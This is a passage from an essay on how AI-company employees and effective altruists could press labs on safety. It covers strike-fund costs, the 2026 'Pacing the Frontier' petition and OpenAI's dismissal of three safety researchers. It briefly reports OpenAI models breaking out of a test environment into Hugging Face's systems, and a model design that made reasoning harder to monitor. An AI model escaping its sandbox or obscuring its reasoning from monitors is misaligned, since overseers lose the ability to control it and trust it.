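Suppose a company dismisses 50 researchers for refusing to work on its next model, and effective altruists support all of them for a year. Twenty of the researchers sue the company, and 20 need immigration lawyers. The legal fees below are the midpoint of AIWI's range, and the other costs are guesses.

| Cost | Calculation | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 × $200,000 | $10 million |
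| Health insurance and payroll taxes | 50 × $40,000 | $2 million |
| Lawsuits | 20 × $110,000 | $2.2 million |
| Immigration lawyers | 20 × $15,000 | $0.3 million |
| Organisers | 5 × $200,000 | $1 million |
| **Total** | | **$15.5 million** |

If each researcher also had $3 million of unvested shares, the group would lose $150 million, almost ten times the $15.5 million cost of supporting them. That cost is about half of what the Survival and Flourishing Fund gave to AI work in 2025, so it is affordable now. Replacing the shares would take five times that fund's AI budget, but less than half a percent of the $40 billion.

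The income in this example is generous compared with other strike pay. The United Auto Workers paid its members $500 a week when they struck in 2023, which would come to $26,000 over a full year. But car workers expected to return to their jobs, and they weren't giving up millions of dollars in stock.

The support looks cheap at about $300,000 a week, since a delay to the next model in the earlier example permanently cost the company about $25 million a week. But this comparison overstates the fund's value, because dismissed people cause less harm once their colleagues have learned their work. Most of the damage would come in the first two or three months, so a fund that paid for a year would mainly serve to reassure people before they acted.

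If a rich donor also replaced the researchers' shares, that would remove the biggest reason not to act, but it would attract people who were planning to leave anyway. It would also make the researchers less believable, because they would no longer be giving anything up.

### Jobs, visas and real work

Most researchers would value a new job more than a year of income, and most could find one within weeks if they were willing to join a rival. Those who aren't have fewer choices. Kokotajlo now runs a nonprofit, the AI Futures Project. According to AIWI, William Saunders now works at Anthropic, which Jan Leike joined in 2024.

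Anthropic has in effect given OpenAI's critics a place to keep doing frontier safety research on a high salary, but its own critics have nowhere comparable to go. OpenAI or Google might hire them, but few people would resign over Anthropic's safety record to work for a company they trust less. Nonprofits could hire some of them, but Redwood's $36 million would pay about 45 researchers $400,000 a year for two years if it were spent on nothing else, and Redwood already has its own staff to pay.

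Visas make it harder to support dismissed employees at short notice. An H-1B holder's new sponsor has to offer a real job that requires specialised knowledge. It must pay at least the going rate for that job in that area, even when it has no work for the person. Immigration officers can visit to check. A charity therefore can't hire 20 dismissed researchers at a nominal salary and give them no work until the dispute is over.

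Supporters could make it easier for employees on visas to resign. Nonprofit research organisations are exempt from the annual limit on new H-1B visas, and a worker who already holds one can usually start as soon as the new employer files its petition. A nonprofit that had written genuine job descriptions in advance could probably hire several people within the 60 days that visa holders have after leaving a job. Supporters could also pay for lawyers much earlier, since some outstanding researchers can apply for permanent residence without an employer's sponsorship. Once they have it, they can resign without losing the right to stay, though applicants born in India or China may wait years for it.

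Immigration isn't the only reason the work has to be real. American charities have to spend their money on charitable purposes, which can include paying a fair salary for research or relieving hardship, but a dismissed researcher with $2 million of vested shares isn't in hardship. Individual donors have more freedom. Researchers might still not want the money, because a year without access to large models is a long time in this field. A fund that wants researchers to remain willing to act should probably spend less on stipends and more on projects with enough computing power to be worth doing.

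### Asking before accepting

People who have a job offer from an AI company can press for safety measures without any of this support, because they have no shares to forfeit and nobody can dismiss them yet. An employee of one of the companies, writing anonymously on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2023, argued that a company cares far more about what such people think than about what its critics post online. The employee suggested using each stage of hiring:

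1. After receiving an offer, the candidate says politely that some concerns would have to be settled first. They might be about the size of the alignment team or a public safety plan.
2. A candidate who declines tells the recruiter exactly why. The recruiter has to explain the failure to a manager, and a reason that keeps coming up may reach the leadership.
3. A candidate who accepts publicly praises whatever the company does well, so that other companies can see what recruits want.

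There is little evidence for this. The employee had seen candidates win concessions and had heard recruiters say that such requests influenced strategy, but named no company, candidate or concession. The post also cited Google's decisions on harassment claims and Project Maven, but those followed protests by thousands of current employees, so they are weak evidence of what one candidate can get in a phone call. The employee compared the conversation to negotiating a salary, but posted anonymously, partly to avoid unsettling their employer.

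Still, the reasoning is sound for a small number of people. A company that has spent months recruiting someone to lead a training run may agree to publish a test result it had planned to keep private if that secures the hire. If an ordinary candidate asked for the same thing, the company could move on to the next name on its list. Candidates would have more influence if several asked for the same thing in the same month, but they usually don't know who else has an offer.

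Candidates lose most of their bargaining power when they sign, so a spoken assurance gives them little protection. Leike's team was publicly promised computing power and still didn't get it. A candidate could instead ask for a contractual right to refuse projects on moral grounds, which Lovely reports that DeepMind's union organisers want for every worker. One researcher with several offers might get that clause more easily than a union could get it for everyone, although it would protect only that researcher.

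### The dispute over 80,000 Hours

The movement also influences who applies to AI companies. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good through their work, has a job board that has sent readers to OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind for years. In July 2024, soon after OpenAI's exit agreements became public, Raymond Arnold, who helps to run LessWrong, argued that 80,000 Hours should remove OpenAI's jobs from the board, including those in safety. He thought OpenAI had shown that it would mislead its own employees, and that effective altruists shouldn't keep sending it talented people.

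Conor Barnes, who worked on the 80,000 Hours job board, replied that it had narrowed its OpenAI listings to roles such as safety and security, where a good person could still do a lot of good. He said a listing wasn't an endorsement of the company. Critics answered that many readers would take it as one anyway, particularly young people who had just decided to trust 80,000 Hours with their careers.

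A small minority can't press a company from inside unless somebody joins it, so a complete boycott would slowly remove the employees who could apply that pressure. But a company that receives a steady supply of safety-minded applicants whatever it does has no reason to treat them well. The job board could avoid some of both problems by listing a company's jobs only while the company met two or three published standards, such as allowing former staff to criticise it. This would give thousands of people making separate career decisions something like collective bargaining power.

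It is unclear how much a company would concede to stay on a career adviser's list. OpenAI and Anthropic can fill most jobs without an adviser's help. They probably depend on the effective altruism movement most for experienced safety researchers, so a company willing to do without those researchers would lose little by being removed.

### Money and friendship at Anthropic

Some critics think effective altruists are the wrong people to support a revolt at an AI company, because they are too close to the people who run such companies. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei, then a researcher at OpenAI, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. The Amodeis later co-founded Anthropic, and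 Karnofsky, by then married to Daniela, joined the company in 2025.

People tied to effective altruism also funded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round in 2021, and Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune pays for most of Coefficient Giving's grants, invested too. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX, whose founder Sam Bankman-Fried was then the movement's most famous donor, put in $500 million the next year. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, and many early employees have pledged shares to charity.

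All this gives AI safety charities a stake in Anthropic's success. Suppose they expect to receive $10 billion of Anthropic shares, and a staff walkout lowers the share price by 5%. They would lose $500 million, more than 30 times the cost of supporting the 50 dismissed researchers. Even an honest grant-maker with two good proposals may find it easier to approve the one that doesn't involve a strike at Anthropic.

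Effective altruists' preference for working from inside may be a bigger obstacle than the money. Many agree with Alexander that worried employees should stay, and they have friends at Anthropic who have stayed. They would rather talk to those friends privately than pay for a picket outside the company. Private conversations may well have improved some decisions, but they leave few traces, and it's hard to think of a case where they got Anthropic's leaders to do something they had resisted.

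The conflict of interest is real but only partial. Donors who sell their Anthropic shares and spread the money across other investments have much less to lose from a strike. Despite his investment, Tallinn signed the 2023 open letter from an institute he had helped to found, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. Ties to Anthropic are also no reason to withhold support from employees of OpenAI or Google, though they allow those companies to say that a rival's shareholders are paying their staff to rebel.

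### A faction's project

Effective altruism has been easier to attack since FTX collapsed in November 2022. In October 2023, Politico described a network of Open Philanthropy-funded advisers in Congress as a billionaire-backed effort to shape AI policy. The next month, a jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud, and after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, opponents also charged that effective altruists would wreck a successful company for their beliefs. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI, accused Anthropic of using fear to get regulation that suited it.

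A company can use this argument against an employee who takes the movement's money. Suppose an engineer reports that her company cut a safety test short. Journalists would normally ask the company why, but if an effective altruist fund is paying her rent, the company can ask them to look into the fund instead. Some readers will then discount her report even if it is true.

FTX's collapse also showed that support can vanish. Its charitable arm, the Future Fund, never paid some of the grants it had promised, and some recipients worried that the bankrupt company's creditors would demand the money back. Before resigning on a donor's promise of a year's income, an employee would want to see the money in a separate account.

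The damage is probably greatest among journalists, executives and legislators. Rethink Priorities, a research group with close ties to the movement, estimated in 2022 that only 2.6% of American adults knew what effective altruism was, so the label can't put off much of the general public. The association also matters less when outsiders can check the evidence. Kokotajlo was well known among effective altruists, but that didn't help OpenAI defend its exit agreement.

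### Public support alongside EA support

Other groups are now competing to speak for people who worry about AI, and many of them distrust both the AI companies and the billionaires who fund the companies' critics. When chief executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, the digital rights group Fight for the Future responded with a statement whose title began *Don't trust the AI bros* and then told readers to take the danger seriously. *Guardrails Alliance* (Constantin, 2026) describes a political fund that tech workers and unions started in June with $5 million to oppose more than $100 million of Silicon Valley money behind pro-AI candidates.

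That $5 million is for elections, so it can't pay a dismissed engineer's rent. But a union can say that it speaks for its members, which no foundation can, and a complaint that AI workers make alongside nurses and warehouse staff is hard to dismiss as one movement's pet cause. Unions also have employment lawyers and decades of experience running strike funds. Effective altruists have more money per supporter and more patience for technical questions, such as how to design a good test for biological weapons risk.

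Unions and effective altruists hinder each other when they want different things. A union whose members fear for their jobs might drop a demand about safety tests in exchange for a promise of no layoffs. Effective altruists might accept a strong safety policy from a company whose products were replacing half its customers' staff. A call for a pause is particularly awkward because some people hear it as a warning and others as an attempt by the leading companies to keep competitors out.

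Effective altruists can work best with unions and campaign groups on narrow demands. Outside testing before a release, or protection for employees who report risks, appeals both to people who fear human extinction and to people who just don't trust big companies. Effective altruists could then pay for lawyers, visas and secure websites, which few members of the public would think of funding, while unions and campaign groups brought in the customers and voters that a company worries about. The staff would need to publish their donors' names, because reporters would eventually find a hidden donor, and to decide for themselves what to demand.

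## The 2026 employee petition to slow AI development

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 people at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and several smaller companies published a joint statement called "Pacing the Frontier". A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that some of its models had broken out of a test environment and into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The signatories asked the US government to help make it possible for every company to slow down together, rather than asking their own employers to slow down.

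*Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues in fewer than 200 words that AI companies may be close to automating AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody can understand or control the results. It adds that society may then need more time, but that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and there is no good way to slow everyone at once. The signatories therefore asked the government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace" automated AI development.

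They didn't specify the tools. A technical tool might let one country check that another's data centres had stopped training new models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, mentions research suggesting that a model's calculations can be repeated exactly if a company reports enough about how it ran them. An inspector could then rerun a sample to check whether the chips had done the work their owner declared. A governance tool might be an agreement on who decides when to slow down, and for how long.

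### Why so many people could sign

The word "pace" came from Jasmine Wang, a program manager on OpenAI's safety team, according to *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* (2026), a letter she later wrote with her colleagues Korbak and Balesni. Mowshowitz thinks the word attracted people who would have refused to call for a pause or a shutdown. One OpenAI employee who signed wrote, "I'm not in favor of stopping". Leo Gao, also at OpenAI, signed because he wanted a slowdown. Neel Nanda signed because he thought having the option to change pace was obviously good. In 2025, he had doubted that even 50 employees would publicly call for a ban on superintelligence.

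Nate Soares was glad the statement existed but thought it played down the danger. He objected that the phrase "emerging risks" could mean models that break out of test environments or machines that replace humanity, so readers and signatories might understand the phrase differently. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated research gets out of control. Mowshowitz agreed with Soares's version but expected the word "stop" would have lost a lot of signatures.

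Many journalists dropped the distinction anyway. ABC7's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) opens by reporting that staff had urged the government to slow AI development. People who read only the news coverage may therefore have thought the employees were asking for much more than they were.

### Who organised it

It is unclear which employees started the petition. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, gave it organisational support. Page Hedley and Steven Adler, who lead Guidelight, used to work at OpenAI. Encode campaigns for AI regulation.

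In October, the Stanford Review, a conservative student paper, attacked the nonprofits over their links to effective altruism. In *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Justin Wang (2026) describes a premeditated campaign that used the petition, the Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation to gain influence. He reports that Hedley spoke at an effective altruism conference in 2016 and later worked for Longview Philanthropy, which had received $17.9 million from FTX's Future Fund. He also lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund among Encode's supporters.

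These links show that the organisers knew people in the movement, which probably helped them collect signatures, but not that anyone planned the events. Effective altruists did not cause OpenAI's models to attack Hugging Face, and it was natural for campaigners to respond to the attack.

The day after publication, Sam Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording, according to Axios. He didn't explain what the company had changed. Soares assumed that every company's communications team had fought over the phrasing.

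### Who signed it

The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list on the first evening, when 867 of the 1,134 signatories had given their names. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that the total reached 1,224 by the next day and 1,324 by 2 August.

The table gives the count for each of the four largest groups. The shares for Anthropic, OpenAI and Google use staff numbers that Andrew Trask took from LinkedIn, as quoted by Mowshowitz. The OpenAI figure of 394 comes from Korbak and colleagues.

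| Company | Signatures on the first evening | Highest known count | Share of staff | Company's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 546 | 9.8% | Endorsed it |
| OpenAI | 330 | 394 | 3.8% | Endorsed it |
| Google | 191 | 199 | 1.9% of DeepMind, or 0.1% of Alphabet | No immediate comment |
| Meta | 62 | 62 | Roughly 0.1% | Declined to comment |

Google's 1.9% is higher than the share of DeepMind employees who signed, because some signatories worked in other parts of Google. Few people, if any, from Elon Musk's xAI signed.

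Managers' approval seems to have made signing much easier. Four times as many OpenAI employees signed "Pacing the Frontier" as had signed "We Will Not Be Divided" by the time the company renegotiated its Pentagon contract. At Google, which did not endorse "Pacing the Frontier", the petition got fewer than a third as many signatures as the earlier letter, though that letter may have appealed to a wider range of Google's staff. About half of the early signatories of "We Will Not Be Divided" hid their names from the public, compared with 24% of those who signed "Pacing the Frontier" on the first day.

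The signatories also included people whom companies would struggle to replace. Dario Amodei signed, as did several of Anthropic's other founders and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Ilya Sutskever, who now runs the start-up Safe Superintelligence, had signed by 2 August. At least five signatories from OpenAI gave pretraining as their job. But none of them promised to stop work.

### A request the companies had already made

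In most earlier protests, staff asked for something their employer could grant, such as Google giving up Project Maven or Amazon setting a climate target. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for something only governments could grant. Refusing to endorse the petition would probably have done the companies little harm, and endorsing it didn't require them to give up any revenue, so both sides of the inequality *F* + *rT* > *C* were close to zero.

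The companies' leaders had already proposed much the same thing. Axios reports that on 4 June Anthropic became the first frontier AI company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause. Four days later, OpenAI published Altman and Pachocki's *Built for broad benefit* (2026), a plan supporting an international body that could slow AI development, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*. Demis Hassabis, who still ran DeepMind, had called for an international standards body.

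Anthropic welcomed the petition and cited its own research from June. OpenAI wrote that the world would need to pace AI progress "at some point in the future". The companies' leaders had not resisted the request and did not have to change their position, so the endorsements fail the first part of the test for decisive pressure.

The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* (2026) reports an objection from Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, that the companies could act without Washington: "They could just stop." This was particularly awkward for OpenAI, which had promised to pause development at the "critical" level of danger in its own safety policy until it had better controls. Several outside experts told Nolan that the Hugging Face incident may have reached that level, but OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did.

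The usual answer is that a company that stops alone will lose ground to its rivals. That is a good reason to ask for government help, but it also means leaders could sincerely support the petition and still refuse everything their own staff might ask of them.

### Altman's promise to outside evaluators

On 12 September, Altman promised outside evaluators what Korbak and colleagues describe as "ongoing, employee-like access" to OpenAI. These evaluators could presumably look through internal records and question staff whenever necessary, whereas outside testers have often had only a few weeks with a nearly finished model.

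This is the most specific thing that a company promised after the petition, but the petition was probably not the reason. The signatories had not mentioned evaluators, and 46 days had passed. Other pressures were much closer:

- METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that OpenAI had allowed to examine the Hugging Face incident, had described their own investigation as brief, and many people in AI safety wanted outsiders to have more access.
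- Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and drew enormous attention.
- On 9 September Senator Blumenthal's office (2026) published a letter accusing OpenAI of limiting independent accountability. He asked whether it had kept information from the two nonprofits.
- Anthropic had just expanded its own evaluators' access. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) describes Altman's promise as following his rival's.

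Employees may still have helped less visibly. Tomek Korbak, one of the letter's three authors, was METR's technical contact at OpenAI during the investigation, and METR's report showed the public how badly the agents had behaved. He acted as the contact as part of his job, and Google's privacy reviewers were also doing their jobs when they slowed Project Dragonfly.

It is too early to tell whether the promise will last. Within three weeks OpenAI dismissed Korbak and his two co-authors, saying they had mishandled sensitive information, which they dispute. OpenAI told NPR that it was still committed to bringing in outside evaluators.

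### What leaders said and did about slowing down

Altman first linked a slowdown to the Hugging Face incident on the day the petition appeared. He said in a podcast interview that the industry might have to pace development to give society time to "harden around these new capability levels". According to Axios, he also said that the incident had forced OpenAI to pause its own training. OpenAI paused training because its models had broken into another company, not because of the petition.

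Events in the six weeks after the petition don't suggest that OpenAI's leaders felt much pressure from it. In August OpenAI dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave the work to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, also left as the company moved safety work into its research division. The Next Web quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, who had signed the petition, as saying that safety work would now have an earlier and more direct role in decisions about models. That may turn out to be true, but a team inside the research division also answers to the people who want the next model finished.

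Leaders became much more outspoken in September. On 8 September, Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, hoped the industry would slow down. OpenAI also wrote that governments should agree on safety standards for when development should slow or stop, and that the United States needed mandatory rules. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that Amodei published an essay on 12 September asking AI companies to slow the release of more powerful tools.

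TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* (2026) connects the chief executives' sudden calls to the resignation at Anthropic, and the timing fits the resignation better than the petition. But Coxon had also signed the petition, and his warning may have spread further because more than 1,300 people in the industry had already endorsed the petition's milder warning.

### Bills in Congress and talks with China

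Members of Congress acted before the employees did. On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, the Democrat Ted Lieu introduced a bill to require a kill switch for AI systems, and the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced a version of the FRONTIER Act. In a press release quoted by Justin Wang, Lieu gave the Hugging Face incident as a reason for his bill. He later connected the petition to the bill as well, so the petition may have helped him argue for a bill he had already written.

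The Trump administration had also begun to restrict AI companies by then. Nolan reports that it had forced Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and delayed the full release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. The petition's organisers seem to have known this would help, because they presented their request as building on "work already underway" to monitor new models.

A later proposal, the SAFE AI Act, comes closer to what the signatories wanted. According to Transformer, the discussion draft has one Republican supporter and would let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. But politicians had other reasons to propose such laws. The midterm elections were approaching, and candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots, none of which the signatories had mentioned.

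The talks with China are even harder to trace to the petition. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI with China and a channel for discussing AI incidents, Axios reported. The channel seems more like a response to the attack on Hugging Face than to a request for ways to pace development. In November, Donald Trump said that he and Xi Jinping had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

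The petition might have made these talks harder. TechRadar reports that China called the American companies' campaign a "Cold War tactic". A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that the companies wanted everyone to stop while they were ahead. But if the people building American AI had said nothing, that official would have had less reason to believe that the United States was worried about anything except China.

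One reader of Mowshowitz's post thought the petition would achieve little in Washington, and compared it to physicists' letters against nuclear weapons. This reader thought employees' letters work when they put pressure on management, as OpenAI's staff did in 2023. Another reader, who sometimes talks to policymakers, replied that such letters are very useful because officials know they don't know what is important, and a credible public warning makes it easier for them to defend acting. Both could be right, since being able to defend a decision doesn't give an official a reason to take a political risk.

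### The slowdown lawsuit

On 18 September, people who paid for chatbots sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). According to the Associated Press, they claimed that the companies' leaders had illegally agreed to slow AI development by publicly supporting a slowdown. Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, because customers then pay the same price for something worse.

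The subscribers who sued seem to have objected mainly to what chief executives had said rather than to the petition, since SpaceXAI is a defendant even though few or none of its staff signed. American courts have also protected joint requests to the government since the 1960s, even when companies ask for rules that would reduce competition. A statement addressed to the US government therefore carries much less legal risk than an understanding between companies to delay their next models.

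The subscribers would normally also need evidence of an agreement. If Altman and Amodei each gave a speech in favour of slowing down and then kept building, it is hard to see what they agreed to or how customers were harmed. The case would be stronger if the companies met privately and then delayed their models by the same three months.

Antitrust law is a problem for anyone who wants employees to win an industry-wide slowdown, since companies may need to meet privately to arrange one. Geoff Penington, an OpenAI employee, warned about it when he signed the petition. Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the issue in November, most opposed a formal exemption but thought regulators should publish guidance. Employees who organise over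 their own working conditions have a separate exemption, but it does not cover their employers.

The lawsuit could make the companies more or less likely to slow down. It gives them a good reason to prefer a government-run slowdown, which is what their staff asked for. It also gives a respectable excuse to any leader who would rather not slow down.

### Did employees persuade their leaders, or give them cover?

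Some supporters think the petition made it respectable to propose a slowdown. John Schulman, who co-founded OpenAI and is now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge" that companies may need to coordinate. In terms of threshold models, employees may have learned from the petition that enough others, including some of their own chief scientists, had already acted for them to act too.

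On a more cynical view, leaders took advantage of their staff's support for a request that required no sacrifice from them. They could show anxious employees that they were listening, tell the public they took the danger seriously and let the government take the blame if nothing happened. OpenAI also signed an open letter that month in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Governments would find it very hard to slow work on such models once they were public. A company that really expected to need a slowdown might have worried more about this.

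Endorsing the petition could have some cost for a company. If an endorsement raised the chance of a compulsory six-month slowdown by one percentage point, and such a slowdown would cost the company $10 billion, the endorsement would cost it $100 million on average. But a leader who shares the signatories' fears would see a slowdown for everyone as a benefit, and one who expects Washington to do nothing would expect a much smaller increase in that chance.

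Meta is the closest to a test case, because its chief executive disagreed with the petition. On the day that Meta's chief scientist signed, Mark Zuckerberg complained that rival companies' talk about AI was "overwhelmingly filled with doom", according to The Next Web. There is no sign that the signatures of 62 Meta employees changed his mind. This supports the cynical view, since the only companies that backed the petition were those whose leaders already agreed with it. However, 62 people are a tiny part of Meta, and Zuckerberg might have found a petition signed by a tenth of the staff harder to ignore.

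Early drafts would be better evidence. If employees began writing in May, before Anthropic and OpenAI made their own proposals, they may have influenced those proposals. OpenAI's changes to the draft would also matter. If the staff's draft had asked companies to commit to something and OpenAI's managers had removed it, the company would have turned a demand on itself into a demand on the government. Internal messages could show whether managers at first discouraged people from signing and gave in as more signed. If so, staff would have won a small but real victory.

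The companies' later behaviour could also help distinguish between the two explanations, and outsiders can observe it without leaks. Schulman wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved. Anthropic or OpenAI could do this by letting inspectors test whether they can verify a pause in one data centre, although the test would use up chips and expose some secrets. They could also support a bill that lets the government limit their progress, and lobby for it in committee. If staff had to push leaders into taking such steps, the petition would look like an early stage of employees changing what the companies do. If leaders who signed it quietly lobbied against the bill, their signatures would mean very little.

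## How companies push back and what the law protects

Employees at OpenAI could safely sign "Pacing the Frontier" because their company had endorsed it. Nine weeks after the petition appeared, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, including Jasmine Wang, whose word "pacing" gave the petition its name. OpenAI says it did not dismiss them for speaking out, but they disagree. Even if they could prove that it did, American law would give them limited help, because it protects employees who complain about their own working conditions much better than it protects those who warn of a danger to the public.

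### A company's options

Leaders who don't want to grant a demand can respond in at least five ways:

- **Wait.** Newspapers move on, and employees with unvested shares have a strong reason to go back to work. The DeepMind staff who signed the 2024 letter about military contracts said they never got a meaningful response.
- **Grant something small.** Google ended forced arbitration after the 2018 walkout but refused to put an employee on its board. A small concession gives the least committed protesters a reason to stop.
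- **Endorse the demand.** This is cheap when somebody else would have to carry it out, as with "Pacing the Frontier".
- **Restrict information.** Staff can't object to a contract they haven't heard of, and many at DeepMind hadn't heard of Google's 2026 deal with the Pentagon. But researchers also need to share results, so secrecy can slow a company's own work.
- **Discipline or dismiss people.** Google did this after the sit-ins over Project Nimbus.

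Dismissals mainly affect the people who remain. The engineer in the earlier example stood to lose $3.51 million in shares, wages and legal fees if the company dismissed her for signing a public demand. Suppose she thinks the chance of this is 1%, then raises her estimate to 3% after the company dismisses a few colleagues. Her expected loss rises from about $35,000 to $105,000. If 400 of her colleagues make the same calculation, those few dismissals raise their combined expected loss from joining the next protest by about $28 million.

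Dismissals can also backfire by giving reporters a story about identifiable people, or by convincing moderate employees that complaining politely doesn't work. A company that wants to remove a critic therefore has an incentive to cite a reason other than the criticism. That reason may be genuine, and outsiders often can't tell whether it is.

### OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers

On 1 September 2026, the news site The Information reported on a technique behind Astra, a new OpenAI model. Models like Astra write out their reasoning before they answer, and safety researchers read this text for signs that a model is planning something harmful. The technique reportedly improved Astra's performance but made some of its reasoning harder for people to see.

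Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026) summarises a *Wall Street Journal* report on OpenAI's response to a suspected leak. In September, OpenAI's security team called Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. The company suspected them of giving details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*, Greenblatt worked at Redwood Research at the time, and their chats with him reportedly had disappearing messages turned on. OpenAI dismissed all three, about 0.03% of its staff, on 1 October.

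OpenAI said that day that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information "outside established company procedures". A week later it told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, with a number of violations by the three (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). On 9 October it wrote that a thorough investigation had found breaches of clear policies (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It did not say publicly what the information was or which rules it meant.

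The researchers gave a separate explanation for each case:

- Korbak, METR's contact in the Hugging Face investigation, says OpenAI's head of safety told him, with nothing in writing, that the company no longer trusted him because of how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote.
- Balesni was trying to get several AI companies to promise to keep their models' reasoning readable, which he couldn't do without talking to outsiders. He says board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
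- Wang says OpenAI told her she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting, and she had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she says, she told the executive within minutes.

All three deny leaking to The Information. In their joint letter, Korbak and colleagues argue they had no motive, because the article damaged their efforts to limit designs that make models harder to monitor. They also mention a rumour about a shared board memo, but say OpenAI never raised it with them.

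These accounts conflict less than they appear to. OpenAI says its policies were clear, while the researchers say the company was still writing some of them during the Hugging Face investigation. Someone whose job is to work with outside evaluators routinely handles sensitive information outside the company, so under a strict reading of the rules, that person would be found in violation before almost anyone else. OpenAI also had ordinary reasons to worry about security. Free Press Journal reports that an OpenAI engineer had been under arrest a few weeks earlier on suspicion of bugging an executive meeting room.

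Wang's case doesn't fully support either side's account. Opening an executive's email has little to do with outside safety groups, which supports OpenAI's claim that there were several kinds of violation. But dismissing her for it would be strange if she reported it herself within minutes. The best evidence would be how OpenAI treated employees in other departments who did similar things, which the company hasn't disclosed.

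### What colleagues, Congress and OpenAI did next

On 8 October the three published their letter to the groups that oversee safety at OpenAI. They asked the company to keep its promise to outside evaluators, to avoid making its models harder to monitor, and to explain clearly how staff may work with outside safety organisations. They wrote that their former colleagues were now afraid to speak, and Wang urged those colleagues to "take a stand now".

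Forlini describes continuing controversy inside OpenAI, but there is no public sign that anyone threatened to leave unless the company took the three back. More than 700 employees had made that threat in 2023 to get Sam Altman reinstated. Staff may have been afraid this time, as the letter claimed. Many may also have believed the company, or been unable to decide whom to believe. Nobody had offered them jobs elsewhere, as Microsoft did in 2023.

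On 29 October, 20 Democrats in the House of Representatives, led by Greg Casar of Texas, asked Altman to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by 13 November. They wanted to know what the three had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns.

They also cited a *New York Times* report about two other employees, who had told executives months before the Hugging Face attack that OpenAI wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so the models could ship on time. Nobody is known to have punished the two employees for speaking up, but the company did not act on their warning, which turned out to be correct. Constantin reports that on the day of the Democrats' letter, OpenAI said it had replayed the records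 through its new monitoring software, which flagged the attack more than 30 hours ahead.

Public support doesn't seem to have helped the three much. OpenAI defended itself several times and repeated its commitment to outside evaluators, but it hasn't rehired the three or publicly answered the Democrats, who were in the minority and couldn't force it to. The Democrats' letter also asked OpenAI to continue its pause on training, testing and tool use for its most capable models until there was independent oversight. The pause wasn't a result of the letter, because OpenAI had already started it.

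OpenAI had dismissed safety staff for disputed reasons before. The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks* reports that the company fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. *OpenAI 8 The Right to Warn* discusses his account, in which the company also objected to his telling outsiders that advanced AI would probably become a government project. He said such conversations were normal, and several dozen former colleagues agreed. In January 2026, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow erotica on ChatGPT. KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week* reports that the company accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false".

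OpenAI may have been right in some or all of these cases. But employees will still become more careful if they suspect that annoying their managers will lead someone to search their messages for a broken rule.

### Acting together without a union

The National Labor Relations Act of 1935 gives most private-sector employees in the United States the right to act together for "mutual aid or protection", whether or not they have a union. In 1962 the Supreme Court ruled for seven machinists in Baltimore who were fired for walking out of a freezing workshop. They belonged to no union and hadn't made a formal demand before leaving.

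To claim this protection, an employee generally has to meet three conditions:

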